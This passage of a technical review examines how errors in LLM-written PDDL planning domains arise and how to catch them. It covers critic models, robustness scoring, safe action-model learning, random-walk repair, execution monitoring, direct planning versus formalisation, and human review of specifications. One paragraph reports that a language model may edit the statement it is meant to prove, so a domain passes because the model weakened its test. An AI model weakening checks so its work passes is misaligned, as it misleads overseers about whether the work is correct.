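In a second experiment, which used better evidence, Ye and colleagues tested 100 household tasks. People operated the robot arms remotely, and human experts made the final judgement of each plan. The planner succeeded on 19% of the tasks when it used the small domain closest to each task, and on 85% when it used a single domain that merged 40 of the small ones. Both versions had perfect scores for syntax and solvability, so these internal scores did not reveal the difference in success rate. Much of that difference comes from coverage, because a domain learned from one short video lacks most of the actions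 that a longer task needs.

Checks by language models remove errors as long as the critic doesn't make the same mistake as the writer. Suppose a language model gets 20 of 100 domains wrong and a critic overlooks 30% of faulty domains. If the critic's oversights are unrelated to the writer's mistakes, six faulty domains get through. But if ten of the 20 errors come from a sentence in the description that the critic misreads in the same way, all ten get through, along with three of the others, 13 in total. An experiment with randomly planted errors would measure the 30% but not this effect.

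Using a different language model as the critic can help catch misreadings peculiar to one model. It helps less when the description is ambiguous or incomplete, because any model must then rely on an assumption, and models trained on similar text may rely on the same one. Adding tests from the same source has the same limitation. If a hundred test plans all assume the truck has unlimited room, they provide no more evidence about its capacity than one such plan does.

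Even a small amount of evidence from outside the language model is more useful, such as a log of real deliveries, a simulator or a rule from a truck driver. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, people supply the invariants so that the language model doesn't have to derive them. The paper also notes that the model may edit the statement it is supposed to prove. A pipeline that accepts rules or tests from a person should therefore prevent the model from changing them, or a domain could pass because the model weakened the test.

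## Guarantees for plans when the domain model may be wrong

People use tests and critics to try to correct a domain model before relying on it. Some planning researchers instead assume that the model is incomplete or unknown, and ask what they can still guarantee about a plan.

### Scoring a plan across possible models

An author who can't complete a domain model can often point to the gaps. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the author mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible, each with a probability (one half by default). With K such items there are 2ᴷ complete models, one for each way of deciding which items are real. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal:

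R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every model Dᵢ in which π achieves g.

Suppose the description doesn't mention how many packages the truck can hold. The author adds a fact, empty(t), which is true at the start, and marks three items as possible: load requires empty(t), load deletes it, and unload adds it back. Each item can be included or left out, so there are eight possible models.

Two plans compete. One is the six-action plan that collects p2 on the way to C. The other makes separate trips, with one more drive:

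load(p1, t, A), drive(t, A, C), unload(p1, t, C), drive(t, C, B), load(p2, t, B), drive(t, B, C), unload(p2, t, C).

| Load requires empty(t) | Load deletes it | Unload adds it | Models | Six-action plan | Separate trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Fails | Works |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Yes | No | Either | 2 | Works | Works |
| No | Either | Either | 4 | Works | Works |

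The six-action plan works in six of the eight models, so its robustness is 75%. The plan with separate trips works in seven, so its robustness is 87.5%. If the author is 90% sure that load requires an empty truck, robustness falls to 55% for the first plan and 77.5% for the second.

These figures treat the three items as independent. Nguyen and colleagues make that assumption in a later version of the paper because describing the correlations would demand too much of the domain author. The assumption is false here, because either the truck holds one package and all three items are real, or it has plenty of room and none of them is. If those two models are equally likely, the six-action plan scores 50% and separate trips score 100%. The ranking is the same, but the 87.5% partly measured how the plan performs when the truck stays full forever after its first delivery.

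An error in the model differs from bad luck because trying again doesn't help. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper may have a fault that stops it lifting heavy balls. If it does, every attempt to lift a heavy ball will fail, so a more robust plan has to include another way of achieving the same result.

To allow such backups, they assume that an action whose preconditions fail leaves the state unchanged and that the plan continues. In their example with eight models, a second action can sometimes achieve the goal after the first one fails. The plan works in six models under this rule, but in only four if any failed action ends the plan. The rule is optimistic, since a driver who tries to force a second crate into a full truck may break both.

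Nguyen and colleagues proved that computing robustness is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. To find robust plans, they translate the problem into a form that an existing kind of planner can solve. This kind of planner looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with a required probability. In the translated problem, hidden facts in the initial state represent which of the possible items are real. *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* describes a planner that instead guides its search with upper and lower bounds on robustness. It beat an earlier planner in most of the domains tested.

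This approach depends on the real model being one of the 2ᴷ. If a language model writes the faulty drive operator and nobody marks at(t, x) as a possible delete effect, the domain's impossible plans score 100%, just like the good ones. Robustness therefore protects only against gaps that somebody suspects. The language model could mark the doubtful items itself, but the score would then depend on how well it judges where it is likely to be wrong. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) generates a weighted set of candidate models and looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them, so the domain's author doesn't have to mark anything, but the right model must still be in the set.

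### Operators learned from recorded executions

For some uses, 87.5% is not good enough. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider settings where a plan must not fail and nobody can replan, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body. Their method learns operators from trajectories, so nobody has to write them. A trajectory is a record of a successful execution that lists the full state before and after every action.

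Let s be the state before a recorded use of action a, and s′ the state after it. For this purpose a state also includes the false facts, written with "not". The learner sets

pre(a) = ⋂ s and eff(a) = ⋃ (s′ \ s).

The learner takes the preconditions of an action a to be all the facts that held before every recorded use, and its effects to be all the facts that changed in at least one. A fact that was missing before even one successful use can't be a real precondition, so the learner drops it. It keeps all the others, even those that look irrelevant. In Stern and Juba's example, a truck drives from A to B while a package is at B, so the learner makes the package's presence at B a precondition of the drive. A second record of the same drive, with the package elsewhere, removes this precondition.

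An effect may never show up in the records. Suppose that driving switches on the truck's tracking device, but the device was already on before every recorded trip. The records contain no evidence of the effect, but the learner has kept "the device is on" as a precondition. In accepted plans, the truck therefore drives only when the device is on, and the device is still on afterwards both in the model and in reality. Stern and Juba use this reasoning to prove that whenever the learned model permits an action, the real action is possible and leads to exactly the same state. This guarantee is stronger than the earlier carry-over condition because it also ensures that the model is right about which facts are false.

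This procedure can't produce the faulty drive operator. One recorded trip from A to B shows at(t, A) becoming false, so the procedure adds that deletion to the operator's effects.

The 2017 learner treats every action separately, so a trip from A to B teaches it nothing about a trip from B to C. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended it to operators with parameters. In twelve competition domains, their learner recovered the real model from at most two trajectories. They also proved a bound for less convenient cases. Let L be the number of ways to fill each predicate with the parameters of each operator. Given

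m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · L + ln(1/δ))

trajectories, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model will fail on no more than a share ε of new solvable problems. In their truck domain L is 6, so setting ε and δ to 5% requires 324 trajectories. (They count two kinds of fact. Counting the packages' locations as a third makes L 8 and raises the number to 412.) For one truck, one package and three places, the 2017 bound comes to about 7,300, and it grows as objects are added, while the newer one doesn't.

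Only completeness depends on the number of trajectories. With none, the learner is still safe because it permits no actions. The share ε also holds only if new problems resemble the recorded ones. Safety doesn't require this resemblance, so a customer with an unusual request is likely to get no plan rather than a bad one.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) mitigates this drawback by keeping two models. The sound model permits only what the records prove to be possible, and the complete model permits whatever they haven't ruled out. A plan from the sound model will work. If the complete model yields no plan, the problem has no solution. If only the complete model yields a plan, the user at least knows that more records are needed. With enough demonstrations, both models converge on the true one.

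Juba and colleagues assume that actions have fixed outcomes, that the records show every fact, and that preconditions and effects are plain lists of facts. They consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses built around robots. Their basic learner also requires every parameter of an action to stand for a different object. The delivery method's idle first step, drive(t, A, A), breaks that rule. An extended version can handle such cases but may need exponentially many substitute actions.

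The assumption most likely to fail is that the vocabulary is adequate. Suppose the real truck has room for only one package, and the records contain no fact like empty(t). A precondition of load(p, t, l) can mention only p, t and l, so the learner can't express "no other package is in t". It learns a load operator with no capacity limit and accepts the six-action plan. The older learner, in Juba and colleagues' version, would have kept "not in(p1, t)" as a precondition for loading p2, because nobody had loaded p2 with p1 on board. Generalising across objects saves thousands of records, but it makes the safety proof conditional on the choice of predicates, even when a language model chose them.

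### Several candidate domains from language models

A service that doesn't exist yet has no records. But if several language models generate different operators from the same description, the differences may show where the description is ambiguous. Tantakoun and colleagues noted in their survey that most methods produce only one domain, and recommended generating several.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025), in *Planning in the Dark*, built the pipeline "without experts" mentioned earlier. They worry that one expert will impose one reading on an ambiguous request. "Managing books", for example, could mean putting them on any free shelf or sorting them neatly by category. Their pipeline works like this:

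1. Several instances of a language model each write all the operators, at a setting that encourages variety. They share a fixed list of predicates.
2. A sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, compares each operator with its English description. The pipeline discards operators that score too low.
3. A program combines the remaining operators in every possible way, and a planner tries to solve the problem with each combination.
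4. The pipeline ranks the resulting plans by how well their operators matched the descriptions. A person can make the final choice.

Mixing operators from different instances greatly improves the odds of finding a domain that yields a plan. Suppose each instance has an even chance of writing a usable version of each of the three truck operators, independently of the others. A single instance gets all three right one time in eight. With five instances, the chance that every operator has at least one usable version is about 91%. Huang and colleagues calculate that mixing raises the probability from less than 0.0001% to over 95%, under assumptions they call reasonable.

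But a domain that yields a plan can still be wrong, as they acknowledge, and mixing actions from different instances can create errors that no single instance made. For example, if load comes from an instance that gave the truck room for one package and unload comes from an instance that ignored capacity, unloading never frees the space and the truck stays full forever.

The filter is meant to catch wrong operators. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder on operators they had deliberately damaged by adding, removing, negating or moving a predicate. They set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold using examples with known answers. At a 90% setting, this guarantees only that a correct operator passes the filter at least 90% of the time, provided that some instance wrote one. Wrong operators may also pass. The guaranteed figure for all three correct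 truck operators passing could be as low as 70%.

*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), which applies the method to robot missions, states a further condition, that the examples and the new case must be drawn independently from the same source. It also explains that the probability is an average over those random draws. A new domain may not resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so the pipeline gives no bound on the chance that its top-ranked plan will work.

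The program could give a stronger guarantee if it accepted only plans that are valid in every candidate domain. Such a plan works if at least one candidate is faithful. For example, if one candidate limits the truck to a single package and another doesn't, this rule would require separate trips. The rule fails when every candidate misses the same condition, which is most likely when the description leaves that condition out.

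### Correcting the domain by trying actions

Interacting with an environment can reveal a condition that the description omits. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the domain and problem files, then improve them by comparing what the files permit with what the environment permits.

One small error in the generated domain can leave the planner with no plan to try, so whether its plan works is a poor guide to revising the domain. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore use random walks, sampling sequences of actions that are possible in the generated domain and trying them in the environment, then sampling sequences from the environment and trying them in the generated domain. The share that can be executed gives a score between 0 and 1, which rises gradually as the domain improves. A search keeps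 the most promising versions, and GPT-4 revises them in response to the mismatches.

| Method | Average share of tasks solved | Random-walk score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans directly, reasoning step by step | 29% | |
| GPT-4 writes the files once | 34% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 revises the files after random walks | 66% | 0.84 |

The method solved seven of the ten environments. The results come from a 2023 model, so the gain from interaction is more informative than the 66%.

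Random walks can expose the faulty drive operator, because the walk drive(t, A, B), load(p1, t, A) is possible in the generated domain but its second step fails in the environment. Random walks can't expose an error that never affects whether an action is possible. For example, if load wrongly added a fact delivered(p), and only goals mentioned that fact, every walk would still run.

A good score doesn't guarantee anything about plans. If 300 random walks from the generated domain all succeed, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such walks would fail. But a planner searches for short plans instead of choosing them at random, and plans are often short because they include an impossible shortcut.

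Oswald and colleagues also object that the method relies on a strong assumption, that an oracle is available to test any plan. In the experiments, a reference domain stood in for the environment, so failed actions did no harm. The method suits a simulator or a video game, but using it with a real truck would mean sending the truck on hundreds of random journeys.

### Monitoring and replanning

Carrying out the plan is an easier way to get evidence about the domain model. In execution monitoring, a program predicts the state after each action and compares it with sensor readings. If they differ, a planner makes a new plan from the observed state.

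*LASP* (2024), a survey of planning with language models, describes LLM-DP, a system in which a language model translates instructions into goals and a symbolic planner finds plans for them. The system executes one action, updates its beliefs about the world and replans if it has learned something new. People supply the domain file, so LLM-DP corrects its beliefs about the current situation but not the operators in that file.

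Replanning may never finish if an operator is wrong. After drive(t, A, B), the faulty truck domain predicts that the truck is at both A and B, but the sensors detect it only at B. The monitor detects this mismatch immediately. But if the planner keeps the same operator, its next plan may start by driving back to A, because the operator predicts that the truck will also remain at B. The truck is then back where it started, and the planner can return its original plan again.

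Correcting the operator as well solves this problem. Under Stern and Juba's rule, a single observed trip proves that the drive operator deletes the old location. Other systems ask a language model to explain the error. Tantakoun and colleagues describe one by Chen and others that uses observations to identify an error, asks the language model for possible causes, and turns them into new preconditions. These causes are guesses, unlike a deletion that sensors have recorded.

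Continual revision also becomes less reliable as problems grow. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) has a language model build and update PDDL files while it explores a text game called CoinCollector. As the game's size setting rose from 3 to 11, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 55% to 30%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 70% to 30%, with 20 trials at each size. In the smallest games, GPT-4.1 repaired 80% of the errors that made the planner reject its files, but in the largest it repaired only 36%.

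The more serious limit is that a monitor detects many errors only after the action. This is acceptable when a truck ends up in the wrong place, because it can drive back. But if the domain model omits a bridge's weight limit, the monitor may not detect the error until the bridge collapses. Replanning helps only if the goal can still be reached from the state that results from the error. When that is uncertain, the options are to accept the restrictive plans that safe learning permits or to have a person check the risky operators in advance.

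### Uncertain methods

The definitions of robustness and safe learning above cover the preconditions and effects of actions, but not methods. Extending them to hierarchies is harder than it may seem.

Suppose the domain's author isn't sure whether a delivery must begin with an inspection of the truck. In flat planning, a cautious planner could add the inspection, since it does no harm. In an HTN domain, a plan must match the subtasks exactly, so it must include the inspection if the method does and omit it otherwise. If both versions of the method are equally likely, no plan has more than a 50% chance of being valid. Task insertion, the variant of HTN planning that lets a planner add actions no method calls for, would make the plan with the inspection valid in both cases.

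Safe learning is difficult for a different reason: a record of actions doesn't show which task each action belonged to. If a driver stops for fuel between loading a package and delivering it, we can't tell from the record whether refuelling is part of every delivery. Someone would have to label the tasks, and the cautious rule of keeping every step that occurred every time could turn a habit into a requirement.

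If the operators are right but the delivery method omits the unload, monitoring also misses the error, because every observed state matches its prediction. If tasks had stated effects, the monitor would find p1 still in the truck when the delivery ends, while the driver is still at C and can unload it.

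## Whether it helps to move errors from plans into the model

A language model that writes a delivery plan directly can overlook that the truck has left location A. If it writes the domain instead, it can make the same mistake by omitting that effect from the drive operator, and many plans may then rely on the faulty operator. Writing a domain moves such errors but doesn't remove them, so the benefit depends on whether people can find and fix them more easily in the domain file than in the plans.

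### The case for a shared file

A domain file is short compared with the plans a planner makes from it. The truck domain has three operators, which a reviewer can read once for any number of deliveries. The file also stays the same between uses, whereas a language model may answer the same request differently the next time.

Corrections to the file also persist. Guan and colleagues observed that language models used as planners, by contrast, tend to repeat a mistake in slightly different situations, so users have to keep giving the same feedback.

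Language models also write useful first drafts of planning domains. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models and found that many of the operators the models wrote were close to the reference versions even when they were not equivalent. They suggested that experts refine such drafts instead of starting from nothing.

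However, corrections can persist without a domain file. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, had DeepSeek V3 plan routes through a small grid with two rooms. A program found the first illegal step in each practice plan and added the right answer for that step to the prompt. After 60 practice problems, 89% of new plans obeyed the rules, compared with 16% when the model had only the instructions. Unlike a symbolic planner, which always applies the preconditions in its domain file, a language model can still break a rule after a correction is added to its prompt. The corrections also came from a simulator that already contained the right rules, and someone who needs a new domain doesn't have such a simulator.

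### The case against

A wrong operator affects every plan that uses it. A direct planner might take the truck's capacity into account in most of its plans even if nobody mentioned it, but a symbolic planner working from a file without a capacity limit will never do so.

When a language model writes a domain, it can leave out useful knowledge that it would apply if it planned directly. In Guan and colleagues' household tests, the symbolic planner sometimes produced plans with odd steps that the domain permitted, such as putting an unused knife on a toaster. GPT-4 rarely included such steps when it planned directly. Its plans also followed ordering instructions that the domain's predicates couldn't express, although many of those plans failed for other reasons.

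The word "verified" may also make people less careful. Someone who would read a chatbot's delivery plan line by line may not check a plan that a validator has accepted, even though the validator used rules that the same chatbot wrote. The most dangerous errors in those rules are often missing preconditions, which a reviewer can't see because they aren't in the text.

### An illustrative calculation

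Suppose a company has 100 delivery problems. A direct planner has a 10% chance of failing on each one, independently of the others. A model-written domain has a 10% chance of containing a fault that spoils every plan, and otherwise all its plans work. These figures are invented, but they show how two methods with the same average can carry different risks:

| | Direct planner | Model-written domain |
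|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 30 |
| Chance of no failures | About 1 in 38,000 | 90% |
| Chance of more than 20 failures | About 0.1% | 10% |

A company that can afford to refund ten customers but not a hundred should prefer the direct planner. If even one failure would be a disaster, the domain is the better choice, because the direct planner is almost certain to fail at least once.

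Suppose a reviewer spots 70% of faults, in plans or in domains, and always fixes them correctly. One review of the domain cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to 3% and the average number of failures from 10 to 3. To get the same average from the direct planner, the reviewer would have to read all 100 plans. But a fault that remains in the domain after review still makes all 100 plans fail, and there is a 3% chance of that. If the company reviews the direct planner's plans but skips the domain because its plans are "verified", the direct planner averages 3 failures and the domain averages 10.

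Testing helps the domain even more. If the company first tries one practice problem in an accurate simulator, it will find any fault that spoils every plan. A practice run of the direct planner shows only whether that one plan works, so the 100 real problems are as risky as before.

Most real faults spoil only some plans. Suppose a fault spoils a share q of them, and the company runs n practice problems chosen at random from the same kind of work. All the tests miss the fault with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The average number of failures among the 100 real deliveries is then

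0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ × 100q = 10q(1 − q)ⁿ.

With ten tests, the worst case is a fault that spoils one plan in 11, because the tests usually catch more common faults and rarer ones cause fewer failures. The tests reduce the average from 10 failures to at most about 0.35, provided that they resemble the real work and the company repairs whatever they reveal. For example, if none of them puts two packages on the truck at once, they can't expose a missing capacity limit.

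Assuming that errors are independent exaggerates the contrast. The repeated mistakes in direct plans suggest that a language model without information about the truck's capacity may fail on every problem with two packages, whether or not it writes a domain first.

### Planning directly compared with writing PDDL

In older tests, language models were so poor at writing plans directly that almost any alternative looked better. The best of the 20 models that Vyas and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced valid plans for 17% of 160 problems, while a symbolic planner solved 86%.

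Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, compared the two approaches with newer models. Each model received an English description of the domain and problem, along with the names and parameters of the actions. It either wrote a plan or wrote both PDDL files for a symbolic planner. VAL then checked the plans from both approaches against a hand-written domain. Each cell below gives the percentage of 100 problems solved, first by direct planning and then through PDDL:

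| Problems | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 to 15 blocks | 98 / 97 | 91 / 69 | 92 / 65 |
| The same with an added constraint | 59 / 60 | 54 / 40 | 48 / 39 |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | 97 / 72 | 44 / 48 | 68 / 29 |
| Blocksworld with meaningless names | 88 / 100 | 24 / 78 | 33 / 100 |
| Finding a coin in a house | 93 / 90 | 89 / 65 | 84 / 52 |

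Direct planning usually did as well as writing PDDL or better, except when the names had no meaning. The second row, where one sentence adds a constraint, is the most relevant to whether errors move from the plans into the model. One such constraint is that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards. With the added sentence, Gemini's score fell by 39 percentage points when it planned directly and by 37 when it wrote PDDL. That is what one would expect if Gemini misunderstood the sentence in both tasks, although we can't tell from the averages whether it failed on the same problems.

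The PDDL files did make some errors easier to repair. Gemini solved 76% of the constrained problems when it wrote the PDDL without the constraint, then added the constraint and fixed any reported errors. The direct planner had no such editing or repair steps.

The main advantage of a domain file is that it can be reviewed once and then reused. The experiment didn't test this, because the models wrote a new domain file for every problem. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, came closer by supplying a correct Blocksworld domain and asking the models to write only the problem file. On problems with 30 blocks, each of the three models solved at most 20% by direct planning. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% by writing the problem file in PDDL, even with 100 blocks.

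On large problems, the 100% score measures translation, because the symbolic planner ran out of time and Jiang and colleagues instead counted a problem file as a success if it matched the reference. They reasoned that every problem had a solution. The result for direct planning is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' finding that the same model solved 97% of problems with 50 blocks. The two sets of problems differ, but the gap is so large that neither figure is a reliable guide to direct planning in general.

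Having a model write a formal program doesn't fully separate describing a problem from solving it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to turn scheduling, logic and Blocksworld problems into programs. In 85% of the attempts, the model began solving the problem in its written reasoning. About 9% of the programs that ran included some or all of that answer. In 37 of 84 cases where the reasoning reached a wrong answer and the program computed its own, the program printed the same wrong answer.

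The overlap was smallest for Blocksworld in PDDL, where about 4% of the reasoning went into solving. In other cases, Amonkar and colleagues almost eliminated the overlap by hiding the problem's specific values until the program ran, and accuracy did not fall. A reusable domain already has some protection against this overlap, because its author writes it before knowing the specific values, such as tomorrow's deliveries.

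### What better planners change

The claim that language models can't plan rests mostly on tests of models from 2023 and 2024. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested later models on 360 new tasks from eight competition domains, some with hundreds of blocks. They gave each model the correct PDDL files and no tools, and checked its plans with VAL. They then replaced all the names with random strings and repeated the test.

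| Planner | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a symbolic planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the strongest symbolic planner in the comparison, which had 30 minutes per task, but its results varied by domain. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

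Newer models are still uneven on other kinds of planning. On *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles involving things like knots and enclosures, GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning problems and 18% of the hard ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *PlanningBench* that leading models often failed to produce complete plans for everyday jobs such as staff rostering and emergency response when many requirements interacted.

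These results remove one reason for writing a domain. Someone who needs a single plan for a well-described problem may do just as well by asking a frontier model for it directly. Better models presumably write better domains too, so the comparison between direct planning and writing a domain will keep changing.

Language models that plan directly still need correct rules. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models a correct domain, and a model given a wrong one will still produce plans that fail, however well it searches. VAL also needed that domain to discard invalid plans. A company that uses a direct planner and wants a mechanical check on its output therefore still has to obtain a domain.

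A symbolic planner that runs out of time returns nothing, whereas a language model can return a plausible plan that doesn't work. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) reports a test of four older models that included ten impossible tasks. The models recognised these as impossible in fewer than 10% of attempts. A symbolic planner that searches exhaustively can prove that the domain allows no plan.

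### How well people find errors

The argument for moving errors from plans into the model depends on reviewers being able to find them there. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of formal specification, and some of it is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set, participants had to decide whether every allowed plan would win, some allowed plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy the rules. They were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

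Participants did well when the rules were sound but were usually wrong when the rules allowed losing plans, which is the same kind of error as an over-permissive domain. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Participants preferred rules written in English to formulas, but the English versions didn't make them significantly more accurate, which is a problem for having users review an English translation of the PDDL. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

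Those participants were new to the task and had little at stake, so a dispatcher reviewing rules for familiar trucks might do better. People can also understand a precondition fairly well when it is written down. In a user study in *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023), participants applied written preconditions of computer programs to particular inputs with 69% to 100% accuracy, depending on the precondition and its wording.

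A reviewer can understand a rule correctly without knowing whether it is the right rule. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes a developer who asks for commands to expire after 60 seconds and gets a design that specifies five minutes. A reviewer who missed the original request can explain the design perfectly and still approve it. Similarly, a reviewer can understand every line of the load operator without realising that the company's trucks hold only one package.

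Experts who follow a procedure do better. For *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with formal specifications, reviewers and tests found 132 specifications that needed correcting. General review by experts found 45, and automated tests of what the programs should produce found 60. Two experts also independently checked each precondition. They disagreed about 13, all of which needed correction, so a single reviewer might have approved any of these faulty preconditions.

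For *AuXSpec* (2026), one reviewer checked 300 specifications against their problem descriptions, asking a fixed question about each part. The review, together with a proof for one problem, confirmed 23 faulty parts, three of them preconditions. The error rate was higher for easy problems (9.7%) than for hard ones (5.5%), so operators that look simple are worth reading carefully too.

For a planning domain, this suggests starting from the company's requirements and asking which line of the file enforces each one. If the capacity limit is missing, that requirement will have no matching line. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing reviewers example runs with the rules, and having them choose between several versions instead of approving or rejecting one. A reviewer who sees two versions of the load action, one with a capacity limit and one without, has a good reason to ask how much the truck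 holds.

### Cheap errors and hidden ones

Moving errors from plans into the model helps more when someone notices a failure quickly. In the invented example, if the first driver to get an impossible plan reports it and the company fixes the operator immediately, there is a 10% chance of one failed delivery, or 0.1 failures on average. If nobody notices until the end of the month, all 100 deliveries can fail. Quick reports help a direct planner much less if its failures are independent, because fixing one leaves the others.

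Video game testing is a good use for generated PDDL because mistakes usually do little harm. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, testers described goals in informal English, and six language models translated them for a symbolic planner. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and some failures came from ambiguous wording. A tester who sees the character walk to the wrong place can rephrase the goal. But if the translated goal is easier than the intended one, the run may succeed without testing the feature, leaving any bug in it undetected.

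Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made a similar distinction in their experiment. If a model named an object that didn't exist, the simulator returned an error and let the model continue, but the episode ended if the model attempted an action whose preconditions didn't hold, because a real system might have done something unsafe or illegal. In a domain file, a misspelt truck name is an error of the first kind, and a missing weight limit for a bridge is an error of the second.

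Some serious errors don't cause a failed delivery for a long time. If the domain leaves out the brake inspection, every package may still arrive on time for months, and each success makes the "verified" label more convincing. Practice deliveries won't expose the omission unless the simulator models brake wear, but a mechanic could find it by checking the domain file. A direct planner can also leave out the inspection, but then the mechanic would have to check every plan.
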